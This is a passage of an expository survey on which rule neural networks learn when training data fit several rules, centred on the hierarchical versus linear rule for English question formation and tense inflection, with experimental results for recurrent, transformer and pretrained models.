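# Which generalization models choose when training data fit several rules

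## Training data that fit more than one rule

Any finite set of training examples fits more than one rule. When those rules give different answers for a new input, the examples alone cannot determine the model's output, which also depends on the model's design and earlier training. Researchers study this by writing a training set that fits two known rules, then testing the model on inputs where the rules give different answers. The method comes from linguistics, and its standard example is the English yes-or-no question.

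Take the statement "The walrus can sing" and the question "Can the walrus sing?" A learner who meets this pair could conclude that English moves the main verb's auxiliary (a helping verb such as *can* or *will*) to the front. The learner could just as well conclude that English moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The statement has only one auxiliary, so both rules produce the same question, and a thousand more pairs of this kind would not help. A relative clause attached to the subject separates them:

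- Statement: The walrus that will eat can sing.
- Main-verb rule: Can the walrus that will eat sing?
- First-verb rule: Will the walrus that eat can sing?

Only "Can the walrus that will eat sing?" is grammatical English. The main-verb rule is hierarchical, meaning that it depends on the sentence's phrase structure. To apply it, a learner has to treat "the walrus that will eat" as one unit. The first-verb rule is linear, since it depends only on word order.

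Training data are ambiguous when two or more rules give the same answers on all of them. A disambiguating test uses cases where the rules give different answers, so the output shows which rule the model follows. The intended rule is the one the designer wants the model to learn, or the correct rule in the grammar of the language. A surface rule is a competitor based on an easily detected property such as word order, length or a particular word. A learner's inductive bias is its preference among rules that fit its training data equally well. This bias can exclude some rules or only favor some over others, and a learner can acquire it from earlier training, as Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Which Features Matter*.

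McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, turned the walrus example into an experiment on small neural networks. The networks learned from 120,000 generated sentences to copy statements and to turn them into questions. The training set left out questions made from statements with a relative clause on the subject, because only those questions distinguish the two rules. It did include such statements in the copying task. Otherwise, a network could reasonably have treated a subject with a relative clause as impossible, and its failure on one would have meant little. The researchers then tested each network on 10,000 new sentences of the kinds it had trained on and 10,000 of the withheld kind. For the withheld kind, they scored only the first word of the question, because that word shows which auxiliary the network moved.

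The same method works for other constructions. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, use it for five tasks, including turning active sentences into passive ones, where "move the object to the front" competes with "move the second noun to the front". Researchers can also make ordinary text ambiguous by filtering it. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, took Wikipedia text and removed the sentences that show whether a verb agrees with its subject or with the nearest noun. Filtered text is more natural than generated text, but researchers can be less certain that they have removed every sentence that distinguishes the rules.

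### The argument behind the design

The design comes from Noam Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus. *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments* (Pullum and Scholz, 2002) traces the name to a 1980 work. Children hear mostly simple questions, which fit both the main-verb rule and the first-verb rule. Chomsky claimed in 1971 that sentences distinguishing the two rules are so rare that a person could go through life without hearing one. Yet when children first attempt such a question, they move the right auxiliary, and Chomsky was sure that none of them makes the first-verb error. He concluded that experience does not select the rule and that children instead have an innate constraint that limits grammatical rules to operations on phrases.

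Every step of this argument has drawn objections. Pullum and Scholz estimated that at least one percent of questions are of the kind that decides between the rules, so even a child who hears little speech would hear about 7,500 of them before age three. Lasnik and Lidz (2016), in *The Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, answer that this count came from newspapers, and that the rate in speech to children is below 0.07 percent of utterances. Berwick, Chomsky and colleagues (2011), in *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited*, add that there is more to explain than word order. English speakers also know that "Can eagles that fly eat?" can only ask whether the eagles can eat, not whether they can fly.

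Researchers have since used neural networks as evidence in the dispute. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) trained models on as few as 10 million words, roughly a young child's exposure, and the models did better than chance on the classic constructions. That counts against the claim that only innate syntax could explain such results, though the models improved less efficiently than children as the amount of text grew. For machine learning, the form of Chomsky's argument matters more than its conclusion about children. Yamaguchi and colleagues, for example, borrow the set-up and state that they make no claim about the original debate.

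### Why ordinary tests cannot separate the rules

Let H be the set of rules that a learner could adopt, and let the training data be pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) of inputs and correct outputs. The rules consistent with the data form the set

C = { h in H : h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i }.

Suppose C contains two rules, f and g, that give different outputs on a nonempty set T of inputs outside the training data. The training data are then ambiguous between f and g, and a disambiguating test draws its cases from T. Every finite data set is ambiguous in this sense, because infinitely many rules fit it, but when experimenters call their data ambiguous, they mean ambiguous between two rules they named beforehand.

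Both f and g make no errors on the training data, so training error cannot be used to distinguish them. As a safeguard, developers usually measure a model's accuracy on held-out examples, which they choose at random and keep out of training. This guards well against memorization, but the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. If that distribution never produces a member of T, f and g agree on every test item, however large the test. If it occasionally does, their accuracies can still differ by no more than the probability of drawing a member of T. If one example in a thousand belongs to T, the gap is at most a tenth of a percentage point, and a random test of 1,000 items has about a 37 percent chance of containing no member of T.

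### Kinds of training

The learner is a child in Chomsky's version, but in the experiments it is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step to reduce the error on the examples. A random number generator sets the parameters' starting values and the order of the examples, and the number used to start the generator is called the seed.

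Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a language model. The model learns to predict the next word, or a hidden word, in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a much smaller set of examples for a particular task or style of response. It starts from the pretrained parameters, so the model already has biases when it trains on examples that fit more than one rule.

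In reinforcement learning, a system, usually called an agent, takes actions and receives a numerical reward instead of correct answers. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The competing rules in this setting are goals. For example, if a coin always lies at the right-hand end of a game level, "get the coin" and "run to the right" earn the same reward.

In preference learning, a person compares two responses, or two courses of action, and picks the better one, and the learner learns a way of scoring them that accounts for the choices. A reward model is trained to score or rank responses, often on comparisons of this kind, and developers often use its scores as the reward when they train another model. Comparisons can also fit more than one rule. If the better response in every pair were also the longer one, a reward model could fit all the data by measuring length.

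### Underspecification

Engineers met the same problem in systems that were not built to study ambiguity. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data. Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A β of 0.5 with a D of 5 gives 0.3, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 10. Pairs that fit the early counts equally well can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude, and which pair the fitting procedure returns depends on the starting guess for D.

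Large networks behave similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the standard test was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated images.

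In underspecification, the intended rule is as accurate as the alternatives on the training distribution, but training may still produce a model that follows a different rule. This differs from cases where a surface rule predicts better than the intended one. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected a doctor's judgment, which might not be recoverable from the rest of the image, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse on the ordinary test. Retraining with a new seed would probably not fix that. Real data sets often mix the two problems, which is a good reason to study ambiguity in data built for the purpose.

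Predicting which rule a model will learn remains an open problem. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small language models, differing only in their seeds, on statements about the relative positions of cities. They then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between cities, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The median model was right on 89 percent of new examples of the same kind, but accuracy on examples that mixed the two regions ranged from 7 to 50 percent. The final pretraining losses (the error measure that training reduces) all lay within a 5 percent band, and picking the models with the lowest loss found the good ones no more often than picking at random. Copying a good model's internal representation into two poor ones raised their accuracy on mixed examples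 to 27 and 28 percent, while training a poor model to imitate the good model's outputs did not help. In this setting at least, the models' ordinary behavior did not reveal which ones would generalize well to mixed examples.

The random seed also affects safety measurements. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), one small model, fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings, received a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that medical-imaging researchers need stronger evidence to claim that one model is better than another, because seeds alone can produce a significant difference. According to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026), researchers still have no precise way to compare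 the inductive biases of different architectures except by running them.

### What a failed test can mean

A model that fails a disambiguating test may be unable to represent the intended rule, may represent what the rule requires but use a surface rule anyway, or may follow neither rule. These failures call for different remedies. More capacity or more pretraining might help in the first case but wouldn't address the second, where the model needs training that favors the intended rule.

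McCoy and colleagues found all three among their networks. They trained simple classifiers to identify the main verb's auxiliary from each network's internal encoding of a sentence. For one type of network, the classifiers did barely better than chance, so the information needed for the main-verb rule was barely readable from the encodings. For several other types, the classifiers succeeded easily, yet most of those networks moved the first auxiliary. Some networks began the question with an auxiliary that was not in the sentence, which neither rule would produce.

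A control task can test whether a model is able to use the intended rule. This is more direct than reading information out of the network, which may contain information that it can't use to produce answers. The experimenter trains the same model on unambiguous data, where only the intended rule gives the right answers, and then tests it on new cases. If the model succeeds, it can learn and apply the rule, so its failure to follow the rule after ambiguous training reflects a preference. If it fails, the experiment with ambiguous data can't show a preference, because the model never had two usable rules to choose between.

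Warstadt and colleagues paired four linguistic features with five surface features to make 20 ambiguous classification tasks, and added a control task for each of the nine features. In one ambiguous task, every positive training sentence has a main verb ending in *-ing* and also has "the" before "a", while each test sentence has only one of these properties. The score is a correlation that runs from 1, when the model always follows the linguistic rule, to −1, when it always follows the surface rule. If a model scored below 0.7 on a control task, the researchers dropped its results for every task that involved that feature. Models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on the controls for two of the linguistic features. Without the controls, their low scores on the ambiguous tasks could have looked like a preference for surface rules.

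A score near zero is harder to interpret. The model may be mixing the two rules, or it may be doing poorly because the test sentences come from different templates than the training sentences. Warstadt and colleagues therefore also tested each model on new-template sentences for which both rules give the same answer. A model that does well on those sentences and scores zero on the disambiguating test can handle the new templates but follows neither rule consistently.

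Success on a disambiguating test also needs careful interpretation, because the test can only separate the rules its designer thought of. A network that produces "Can the walrus that will eat sing?" is not following the first-verb rule, but it could be following another word-order rule, such as "move the first auxiliary that does not come directly after *that*". This rule fits all the simple training pairs but fails on "The walrus that the newt will chase can sing", where it moves *will*. Lasnik and Lidz similarly argue, against researchers who count deciding sentences in children's input, that evidence against one competing rule does not rule out the others.

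## Hierarchical and linear rules in networks trained from scratch

A network that forms questions by moving the main verb's auxiliary may favor hierarchical rules in general, or it may be responding to something peculiar to questions. Researchers usually add a second task, tense inflection, because question formation alone can't distinguish these explanations. The networks start from random parameters and learn only from short generated sentences, unlike pretrained models, which often choose the hierarchical rule on the same tasks.

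### The two tasks

*Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) used both tasks. In question formation, the network receives a statement with a marker indicating whether to turn it into a question or copy it.

- Ambiguous: "The newts do see my yak who does fly" becomes "Do the newts see my yak who does fly?" under both rules.
- Disambiguating: "The newts who don't fly do see my yak" becomes "Do the newts who don't fly see my yak?" under the hierarchical rule and "Don't the newts who fly do see my yak?" under the linear rule.

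In tense inflection, the network turns a past-tense sentence into the present tense. English past-tense verbs such as *swam* have the same form for singular and plural subjects, so the network has to choose between *swims* and *swim*. The hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject, while the linear rule makes it agree with the most recent noun.

- Ambiguous: "My zebra by the yak swam" becomes "My zebra by the yak swims" under both rules, because both nouns are singular.
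- Disambiguating: "My zebra by the yaks swam" becomes "My zebra by the yaks swims" under the hierarchical rule and "My zebra by the yaks swim" under the linear rule.

Because networks often drop or confuse words in longer outputs, researchers usually score only the form of the main verb in tense inflection, just as they score only the first word of a question. On test items where the two rules give different answers, a network that always follows the hierarchical rule scores 100 percent, and one that always follows the linear rule scores 0.

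### Recurrent networks

The early experiments used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a list of numbers, the hidden state, after each word. The network's encoder reads the statement, and its decoder writes the output. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues compared three designs for the update step: the simple recurrent network (SRN), the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and long short-term memory (LSTM). They built each with and without attention, which lets the decoder use the encoder's earlier states. For each of the six combinations, they trained 100 networks on each of two artificial languages.

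Only the GRU with attention strongly favored moving the main auxiliary. The GRU without attention and most of the LSTMs moved the first auxiliary almost every time, and the SRNs showed little preference.

The two languages differed only in their auxiliaries. The first used *can*, *could*, *will* and *would*, which have the same form after any subject. The second used *do*, *does*, *don't* and *doesn't*, which agree with the subject. In "The walruses that the newt does confuse do high-five your peacocks", for example, *do* agrees with *walruses* even though *newt* is closer. This agreement is not direct evidence of how to form a question, but it does show that a verb can depend on a noun on the far side of a relative clause. All six designs were significantly more likely to move the main auxiliary when they learned the language with agreement.

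A correct first word is weak evidence that a network has learned the whole rule, though. Across the 100 GRUs with attention, only about 3 percent of the output questions both put the main auxiliary in front and removed it from its original position. In 24 percent, the network put the main auxiliary in front and deleted the other one, as in "Could his newt who giggle could swim?" Children learning English never made this error in the study that McCoy and colleagues used for comparison. Another 21 percent deleted nothing, which is a common mistake among children.

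The 2020 study split attention into two types. Location-based attention selects a position in the sentence without using the content there, while content-based attention uses the content to select the position. This table gives the median score of 100 networks of each design on the disambiguating items. It omits the SRN without attention, which failed to learn the training tasks.

| Network | Question formation | Tense inflection |
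|---|---|---|
| SRN, location-based attention | 43% | 0% |
| SRN, content-based attention | 64% | 0% |
| GRU, no attention | 1% | 4% |
| GRU, location-based attention | 78% | 0% |
| GRU, content-based attention | 17% | 0% |
| LSTM, no attention | 2% | 4% |
| LSTM, location-based attention | 5% | 0% |
| LSTM, content-based attention | 1% | 0% |
| Ordered-neurons LSTM | 5% | 5% |
| Tree-structured GRU | 99% | 94% |

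The GRU with location-based attention and the SRN with content-based attention both favored the hierarchical rule for questions, but they scored 0 on tense inflection. A general preference for hierarchical rules therefore does not explain why they chose the main auxiliary in questions.

Part of the difference between GRUs and LSTMs may come from counting. The values in an LSTM's internal memory can grow without limit, so it can count the words it has read, which makes "first auxiliary" easy to compute. A GRU keeps its values between −1 and 1. This limit has no obvious connection to grammar, but adding or removing it changed which rule the networks favored. When McCoy and colleagues put a similar limit on the LSTM with location-based attention, its score on questions rose from 5 to 43 percent. Removing the limit from the corresponding GRU lowered its score from 78 to 54 percent.

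### Networks built around parse trees

The tree-structured GRU follows each sentence's correct parse tree. Its encoder combines the vectors for neighboring words into a vector for the phrase, then keeps combining phrases until one vector represents the whole sentence. The decoder reverses this process. The subject occupies one branch of the tree no matter how long its relative clause is, so the main auxiliary keeps the same position relative to the subject.

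The network needed both a tree-structured architecture and the correct trees. It scored 5 percent on questions and 7 percent on tense inflection when given trees that always branched to the right. An ordinary GRU that received the correct parse as brackets in the text scored 35 and 0 percent on the same tasks. The ordered-neurons LSTM, designed to form its own implicit trees, behaved like an ordinary LSTM.

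The tree-structured GRU learned the linear rule almost perfectly in both tasks when the training data fit only that rule. Its hierarchical answers after ambiguous training therefore reflected a preference rather than an inability to learn the linear rule. McCoy and colleagues concluded that human-like generalization may require syntactic structure in the learner itself, at least when it learns from text alone.

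### Training long after the data fit

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have no recurrence. Instead, they process a sentence through a series of layers that use attention to combine information from different positions. Jackson Petty and Robert Frank reported in *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) that these networks also favored the linear rule. They ended training when accuracy on held-out examples stopped improving, a common practice called early stopping. Those examples fit both rules, so accuracy on them could not show a change from one rule to the other.

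Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained transformers for 300,000 steps, far beyond the point where early stopping would have ended training. At the best depth, average accuracy on disambiguating questions was below 40 percent at that point and eventually approached 90 percent. On tense inflection, it rose from below 50 to nearly 80 percent. They call this delayed change structural grokking, after grokking, in which a network starts to succeed on new examples long after it has fit its training examples.

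Depth also mattered. Murty and colleagues trained ten networks at each of five depths, from 2 to 10 layers, and counted how many ever passed 80 percent. Most networks of intermediate depth did, but few or none of the shallowest and deepest did.

To look for a cause, the researchers measured how closely each network's internal computation resembled one that combines words along a tree. The resemblance grew during training at every depth and was strongest at the end in the depth that generalized best. Parameter size and attention sparsity also grew, but they did not distinguish successful depths from unsuccessful ones. On this account, a network first fits the training data without the hierarchical rule, and its computation then becomes more tree-like until it gives hierarchical answers to new kinds of sentences. The evidence is a correlation, and having approximately correct internal trees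 was not enough, because even the unsuccessful networks developed trees close to the correct parses.

### What the network has to predict

Murty and colleagues had also changed the training objective, the quantity that training improves. They trained language models to predict every word of the statement and then every word of the question. The earlier networks used a sequence-to-sequence objective, which measures errors only in the output, the question.

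Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers with five objectives, using the same number of steps for each objective within a task. Only language modeling gave high scores on all five tasks, averaging roughly 75 percent on English questions and tense inflection. For questions, they also varied the depth, width and number of attention heads for the other four objectives, but none matched language modeling. The closest, at 60 percent, was a variant that processes text as a language model does but computes its loss only on the output. In some settings, this variant matched language modeling on German questions and passive sentences. Like the transformers, a GRU learned the hierarchical rule for questions when trained with language modeling but not with the sequence-to-sequence objective.

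Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the reason is simplicity, which at first sounds backwards, since "move the first auxiliary" looks like the simpler rule. But a language model has to account for whole sentences, and a description that uses phrases may be simpler overall. They tested the idea with a Bayesian comparison of grammars. For a grammar G and training data D,

p(G | D) ∝ p(D | G) · p(G).

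The prior, p(G), is higher for grammars with fewer symbols and rules. The likelihood, p(D | G), is the probability that the grammar assigns to the sentences in the data. The posterior, p(G | D), is proportional to their product.

The researchers used a simplified agreement task, in which the network continues a phrase such as "my zebra by the yaks" with a verb. They wrote four grammars for the task. One is hierarchical, one is linear, one lists every sentence type (a pattern such as "determiner, singular noun, verb"), and one lets any category of word follow any other. Values closer to zero are better.

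| Grammar | Log prior, 120 types | Log likelihood, 120 types | Log posterior, 120 types | Log posterior, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
| List of sentence types | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
| Any category after any other | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

With 120 sentence types, the linear grammar fits the data slightly better but needs 63 rules. The hierarchical grammar needs only 38, because it can describe a noun phrase once and reuse that description wherever one occurs. This gives it a better prior, which outweighs its slightly worse fit, and transformers trained on these data scored close to 100 percent. With 12 types, the grammar without structure has the best posterior, and the transformers scored close to 50 percent, which indicates no preference between the rules.

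The match between grammars and networks is suggestive, but it rests on one task and two data sets. Ahuja and colleagues do not claim that the networks contain these grammars.

### Sentences with a clause in the middle

The larger data set also has relative clauses, including some that modify subjects, while the smaller one has none. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found in *Sometimes I am a Tree* that such clauses can determine which rule a model learns.

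A center-embedded clause interrupts the clause that contains it, as in "The newts who don't fly do see my yak". In a right-branching sentence, such as "The newts do see my yak who does fly", the extra clause comes at the end. When the question data are ambiguous, center-embedded sentences can appear only in the copying task. Qin and colleagues varied the share of center-embedded sentences in that task and left the questions unchanged.

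Models that copied only center-embedded sentences strongly favored the hierarchical rule. When 1 percent of the copied sentences were center-embedded and the rest were right-branching, the models reliably learned the linear rule. Without any center-embedded sentences, accuracy was about 25 percent, roughly what guessing among the four auxiliaries would give. These models had never seen a relative clause on a subject, so their failure is weak evidence about which rule they prefer. Comparing the 1 percent mixture with the fully center-embedded data gives better evidence, because both groups of models had seen the kind of sentence used in the test.

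The proposed mechanism depends on predicting the copied sentences. In a right-branching sentence, the auxiliary comes directly after the subject noun, so a model can choose *do* or *does* from the previous word. In a center-embedded sentence, a clause of varying length separates them. A model that relies on word sequences would need many patterns to cover the possible clauses, whereas a tree connects the subject to its verb directly. Once a model has learned that connection for copying, it can use the connection to find the main auxiliary when forming a question. This would also explain why agreement helped the recurrent networks, since tracking the subject across the clause helps a network predict the correct verb form.

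Results on the tense task supported the same conclusion. When 5 percent of the training sentences were center-embedded, most models scored below chance on right-branching test sentences. As the share rose to 50 percent, most models learned to apply the hierarchical rule to both kinds of sentence.

### Different seeds, different rules

Networks trained on identical data with identical settings can learn different rules. In the 2020 experiments by McCoy and colleagues, SRNs with content-based attention scored from 17 to 90 percent on questions, depending only on the random seed. In 2018, one LSTM with attention was almost perfect, although most of the other 99 did badly.

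One reason may be that a network can contain a subnetwork for each rule. Ahuja and colleagues looked for these subnetworks by switching off selected attention heads, the units within a layer that each carry out their own attention operation, without changing any other parameter. After 15,000 training steps, a language model scored 30 percent on disambiguating questions. With one selection of heads, the same model scored 100 percent, and with another it scored 0 while still answering ambiguous questions perfectly. The researchers could find both subnetworks through most of training. The method failed on untrained networks, so the selection procedure had not created the rules itself. When the researchers added 10,000 examples that contradicted the linear rule to a training set of 100,000, they could no longer find a linear subnetwork.

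Qin and colleagues followed the competition over time. On the original question data, all their runs went through a stage at 0 percent on the disambiguating test, after the training loss had leveled off. Accuracy then began to rise, but in many runs it swung up and down for the rest of training, even though performance on ambiguous examples stayed steady. To measure the swings, the researchers tested each model every 2,000 steps and averaged the size of the change from one test to the next:

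TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|,

where T is the set of test times and Accₜ is the accuracy at time t.

Across five mixtures of copied sentences, with 50 seeds for each, every stable run ended at about 0 or 100 percent. A model that stayed at 50 percent would also have counted as stable, so the measure did not guarantee this result. Qin and colleagues conclude that runs stabilize only when the model consistently follows one rule. The mixture of sentences affects how likely the model is to learn each rule, and with mixed data more runs fail to settle on either.

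Training can be stable even when models adopt no general rule, if the data are very repetitive. This happened when the copied sentences were all center-embedded but had fewer than five distinct syntax trees. The models applied the hierarchical rule to sentence structures like those they had seen and guessed on very different ones. Runs were unstable with 5 to 20 trees and reliably settled on the hierarchical rule with 50 or more.

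*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) examined how these split outcomes change with data and model size, using 80 seeds per setting. When 10 percent of the copied sentences were center-embedded, some models scored 0 and others between 80 and 100 percent. Raising the share to 100 percent did not eliminate the linear outcome, possibly because the sentences were not varied enough. At a share of 90 percent, the scores of three-layer models formed a single cluster around 70 percent, while most six-layer models reached 100 percent but some scored 0. Greater depth made models apply a rule more consistently, but it did not ensure that they applied the intended one.

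The split also appeared when the researchers measured the models' loss instead of counting correct answers, so the scoring method did not cause it. Zhao and colleagues argue more generally that an ability can seem to appear suddenly at a certain model size when the only change is a gradual one in the probability of a successful run.

An average score can therefore be far from the scores of almost all the networks it summarizes. A small sample can also hide the variation between runs. If each run had an 80% chance of learning the hierarchical rule and otherwise learned the linear one, about a third of experiments with five seeds would produce only hierarchical runs, and the preference would look completely reliable.

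### Adding a stack

DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, tried to encourage hierarchical rules without parse trees or extremely long training. They gave networks a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. Many parsers use one. When a relative clause separates a subject from its main verb, a parser can keep the subject on the stack, add and remove the parts of the clause above it, and find the subject on top again when it reaches the main verb.

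Ordinary training adjusts parameters in small steps, which doesn't work with an all-or-nothing choice to store or remove an item. The network therefore gives each action a weight, and the stack returns a blend of the results. A more elaborate version, the nondeterministic stack, tracks many possible sequences of actions at once, so the network doesn't have to settle on one parse while still reading.

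The researchers trained five copies of each design as language models, with early stopping. They scored each model by the average probability it gave to the correct answer. On the first word of disambiguating questions, a plain transformer scored 65 percent, a transformer with one nondeterministic stack layer scored 73 percent, and one with two such layers scored 86 percent. Scores varied enough between copies to make this ranking uncertain.

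The designs differed more clearly on whole questions than on first words. The plain transformer gave the correct question an average probability of 0.5 percent and the linear rule's question 11 percent, so its good results on first words had not come from consistently using the hierarchical rule. The transformer with one nondeterministic stack layer gave the correct question 32 percent and the linear rule's question 2 percent.

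The advantage did not extend to a version of tense inflection that uses *do* and *does*, where all the transformers still favored the linear rule. The plain transformer scored 15 percent, and the best one, which had one nondeterministic stack layer, scored 48 percent.

### Where the studies disagree

Murty and colleagues blamed the earlier linear results on early stopping and on networks that were too shallow or too deep. Stopping time clearly matters, because accuracy in their runs rose long after the usual stopping point. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the sequence-to-sequence transformers that Ahuja and colleagues trained for 300,000 steps still failed on questions, at depths from 2 to 16 layers.

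Language modeling alone doesn't explain which rule a network learns. A GRU with location-based attention favored the main auxiliary under the sequence-to-sequence objective, and Qin and colleagues' language models learned the linear rule when nearly all the copied sentences were right-branching. Ahuja and colleagues emphasize the objective and Qin and colleagues emphasize the data, but these views are compatible because each group held the other's factor fixed. Ahuja and colleagues' question data always included center-embedded sentences to copy, and all of Qin and colleagues' models were language models.

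The early-stopped results are harder to reconcile. DuSell and Cotterell's plain transformer scored 65 percent on first words, while Murty and colleagues' transformers averaged less than 40 percent at the early-stopping point. Both groups used language modeling, but they trained networks of very different sizes and scored answers differently. Neither study isolates the cause of the gap in scores.

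The reported effect of depth depends partly on how researchers count successes. Murty and colleagues counted a run as a success if its accuracy ever passed 80 percent, which could include runs that later moved back toward the linear rule. The same threshold would exclude most of the three-layer models that Zhao and colleagues found clustered around 70 percent, even though those models usually chose the main auxiliary.

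Qin and colleagues point out that the simplicity explanation does not show why models learn the linear rule first, or why runs on the same data end with different rules. A ranking of grammars depends only on the data and the prior, so it is the same for every seed. The ranking might explain why one outcome is more common, but predicting the outcome of a particular run would also require explaining how training moves from one rule to the other.

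## Rule preferences acquired from pretraining text

Inductive bias can come from earlier training as well as from architecture. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore learn different rules from the same data if only one of them was pretrained on Wikipedia.

Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Coloring the Blank Slate*, measured the effect of pretraining by fine-tuning four pretrained sequence-to-sequence transformers on ambiguous question data. T5 and BART had been pretrained on English, while mT5 and mBART are multilingual versions. On disambiguating English questions, T5 put the main auxiliary first 87 percent of the time, mT5 99 percent, BART 96 percent and mBART 59 percent. A small transformer trained from scratch on the same data did so 7 percent of the time and moved the first auxiliary in nearly all the other cases.

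The pretrained models also had 12 layers, while the small transformer had one. As a control, the researchers replaced the pretrained parameters with random ones and trained the large networks again. None of them scored above 50 percent on English questions at any point in 500 passes through the data. They did not consistently follow the linear rule either, perhaps because 100,000 examples are too few for networks of that size. The control shows that size alone did not produce the hierarchical answers, but it provides little evidence about which rule a large network would learn without pretraining.

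### Evidence already in the pretraining text

Ordinary text contains questions such as "Has the man who has gone seen the cat?", which contradict the first-verb rule. Pretraining text may include many such questions, so a model's training data as a whole may be unambiguous even though its fine-tuning data are ambiguous.

Researchers call these sentences direct evidence because they contain the construction in question. Indirect evidence lacks the construction but is informative about it. For example, sentences with agreement across a relative clause helped McCoy and colleagues' recurrent networks. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (Oba, Oseki and colleagues, 2024) uses a finer scale, from a sentence identical to the test item, through one with the same structure but different words, to one that differs in both.

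Mueller and colleagues searched 118 million English sentences from mT5's pretraining text for direct evidence, counting only statements next to the matching question. They found 13 such pairs with two auxiliaries, all of which fit both rules, and estimated that all of mT5's English pretraining included about two pairs that fit only one rule. Warstadt (2022), in *Artificial Neural Networks as Models of Human Language Acquisition*, considers this definition too narrow, because a question can contradict the first-verb rule without a matching statement beside it. Counting such questions, Warstadt estimates that large pretrained models are exposed to about a hundred thousand examples. This estimate is rough because it relies on a rate of one sentence in a thousand, which comes from a sample with only two clear cases. The narrow count is easier to defend when the task is to turn a statement into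 a question, as it was for mT5.

### Child-directed speech and model depth

Training on less text, and on text closer to what children hear, gives a model less direct evidence. In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained LSTMs and transformers to predict the next word in CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with children. After removing the children's own utterances, they had 9.6 million words.

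The networks did well on many other grammatical contrasts but poorly on questions. For each statement, such as "The dog who has seen a boy did try", the researchers built six candidate questions. They put either auxiliary in front, then deleted the first auxiliary, the main auxiliary or neither from the rest of the sentence. Two of the six questions follow from rules that depend only on hierarchical structure. The LSTMs preferred one of those two in 26 percent of cases and the transformers in 27 percent, below the one third expected by chance. The question preferred most often was "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which puts the first auxiliary in front but omits the main one.

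In a second experiment, the networks learned to form questions from 10,870 real pairs, and the first words of their questions again fit the linear rule better. Pretraining on next-word prediction made LSTMs slightly more hierarchical and transformers less hierarchical. For certain pairs of auxiliaries, a network usually began the question with the same auxiliary wherever it stood in the statement, which fits neither rule. Yedetore and colleagues conclude that children need either stronger biases than these networks have or information that text lacks, such as intonation and the visible scene.

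In *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, Mueller and Linzen (2023) found that models trained on the same kind of text generalized much more hierarchically. They pretrained T5-style models to restore hidden stretches of text in 5 million words of CHILDES, then fine-tuned them on 100,000 ambiguous examples. This table shows how often the models put the main auxiliary first on disambiguating questions.

| Layers in the encoder and in the decoder | Child-directed speech, 5 million words | Wikipedia, 10 million words |
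|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 8% |
| 4 | 58% | 35% |
| 8 | 73% | 46% |
| 16 | 70% | 48% |

Models needed 100 million words of web text or Simple Wikipedia, or a billion words of ordinary Wikipedia, to pass 50 percent. Simpler language may help because the same words recur in more contexts, or because more sentences are short and have an obvious structure. The experiment does not separate these explanations. Adding the child-directed speech to 100 million words of web text did not help, and the score fell from 67 to 60 percent. Mueller and Linzen suggest that training on the simple text first might help, but they did not test this.

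Across a set of publicly released T5 models, accuracy rose with parameter count nearly three times as steeply when the extra parameters came from more layers as when they came from wider feedforward layers. One possible reason is that each layer can combine phrases from the layer below, so a deeper network can represent larger phrases.

Mueller and Linzen pretrained each of their own configurations only once. Yang and Park found that the pretraining seed alone can change how a model generalizes, so a gap as small as 70 versus 73 percent is weak evidence that two configurations differ. The advantage of child-directed speech over Wikipedia is better supported because it appeared in all eight configurations.

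The conflict with Yedetore and colleagues' results has several possible causes, including the pretraining objective, the architecture and the fine-tuning data. Mueller and Linzen's fine-tuning set included copying examples whose subjects had relative clauses, and Qin and colleagues found that such examples push models toward the hierarchical rule. Parents' real questions contain few subjects with relative clauses. But the fine-tuning data cannot fully explain the conflict, because the models pretrained on Wikipedia were fine-tuned on the same set and scored far lower.

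### Removing the direct evidence

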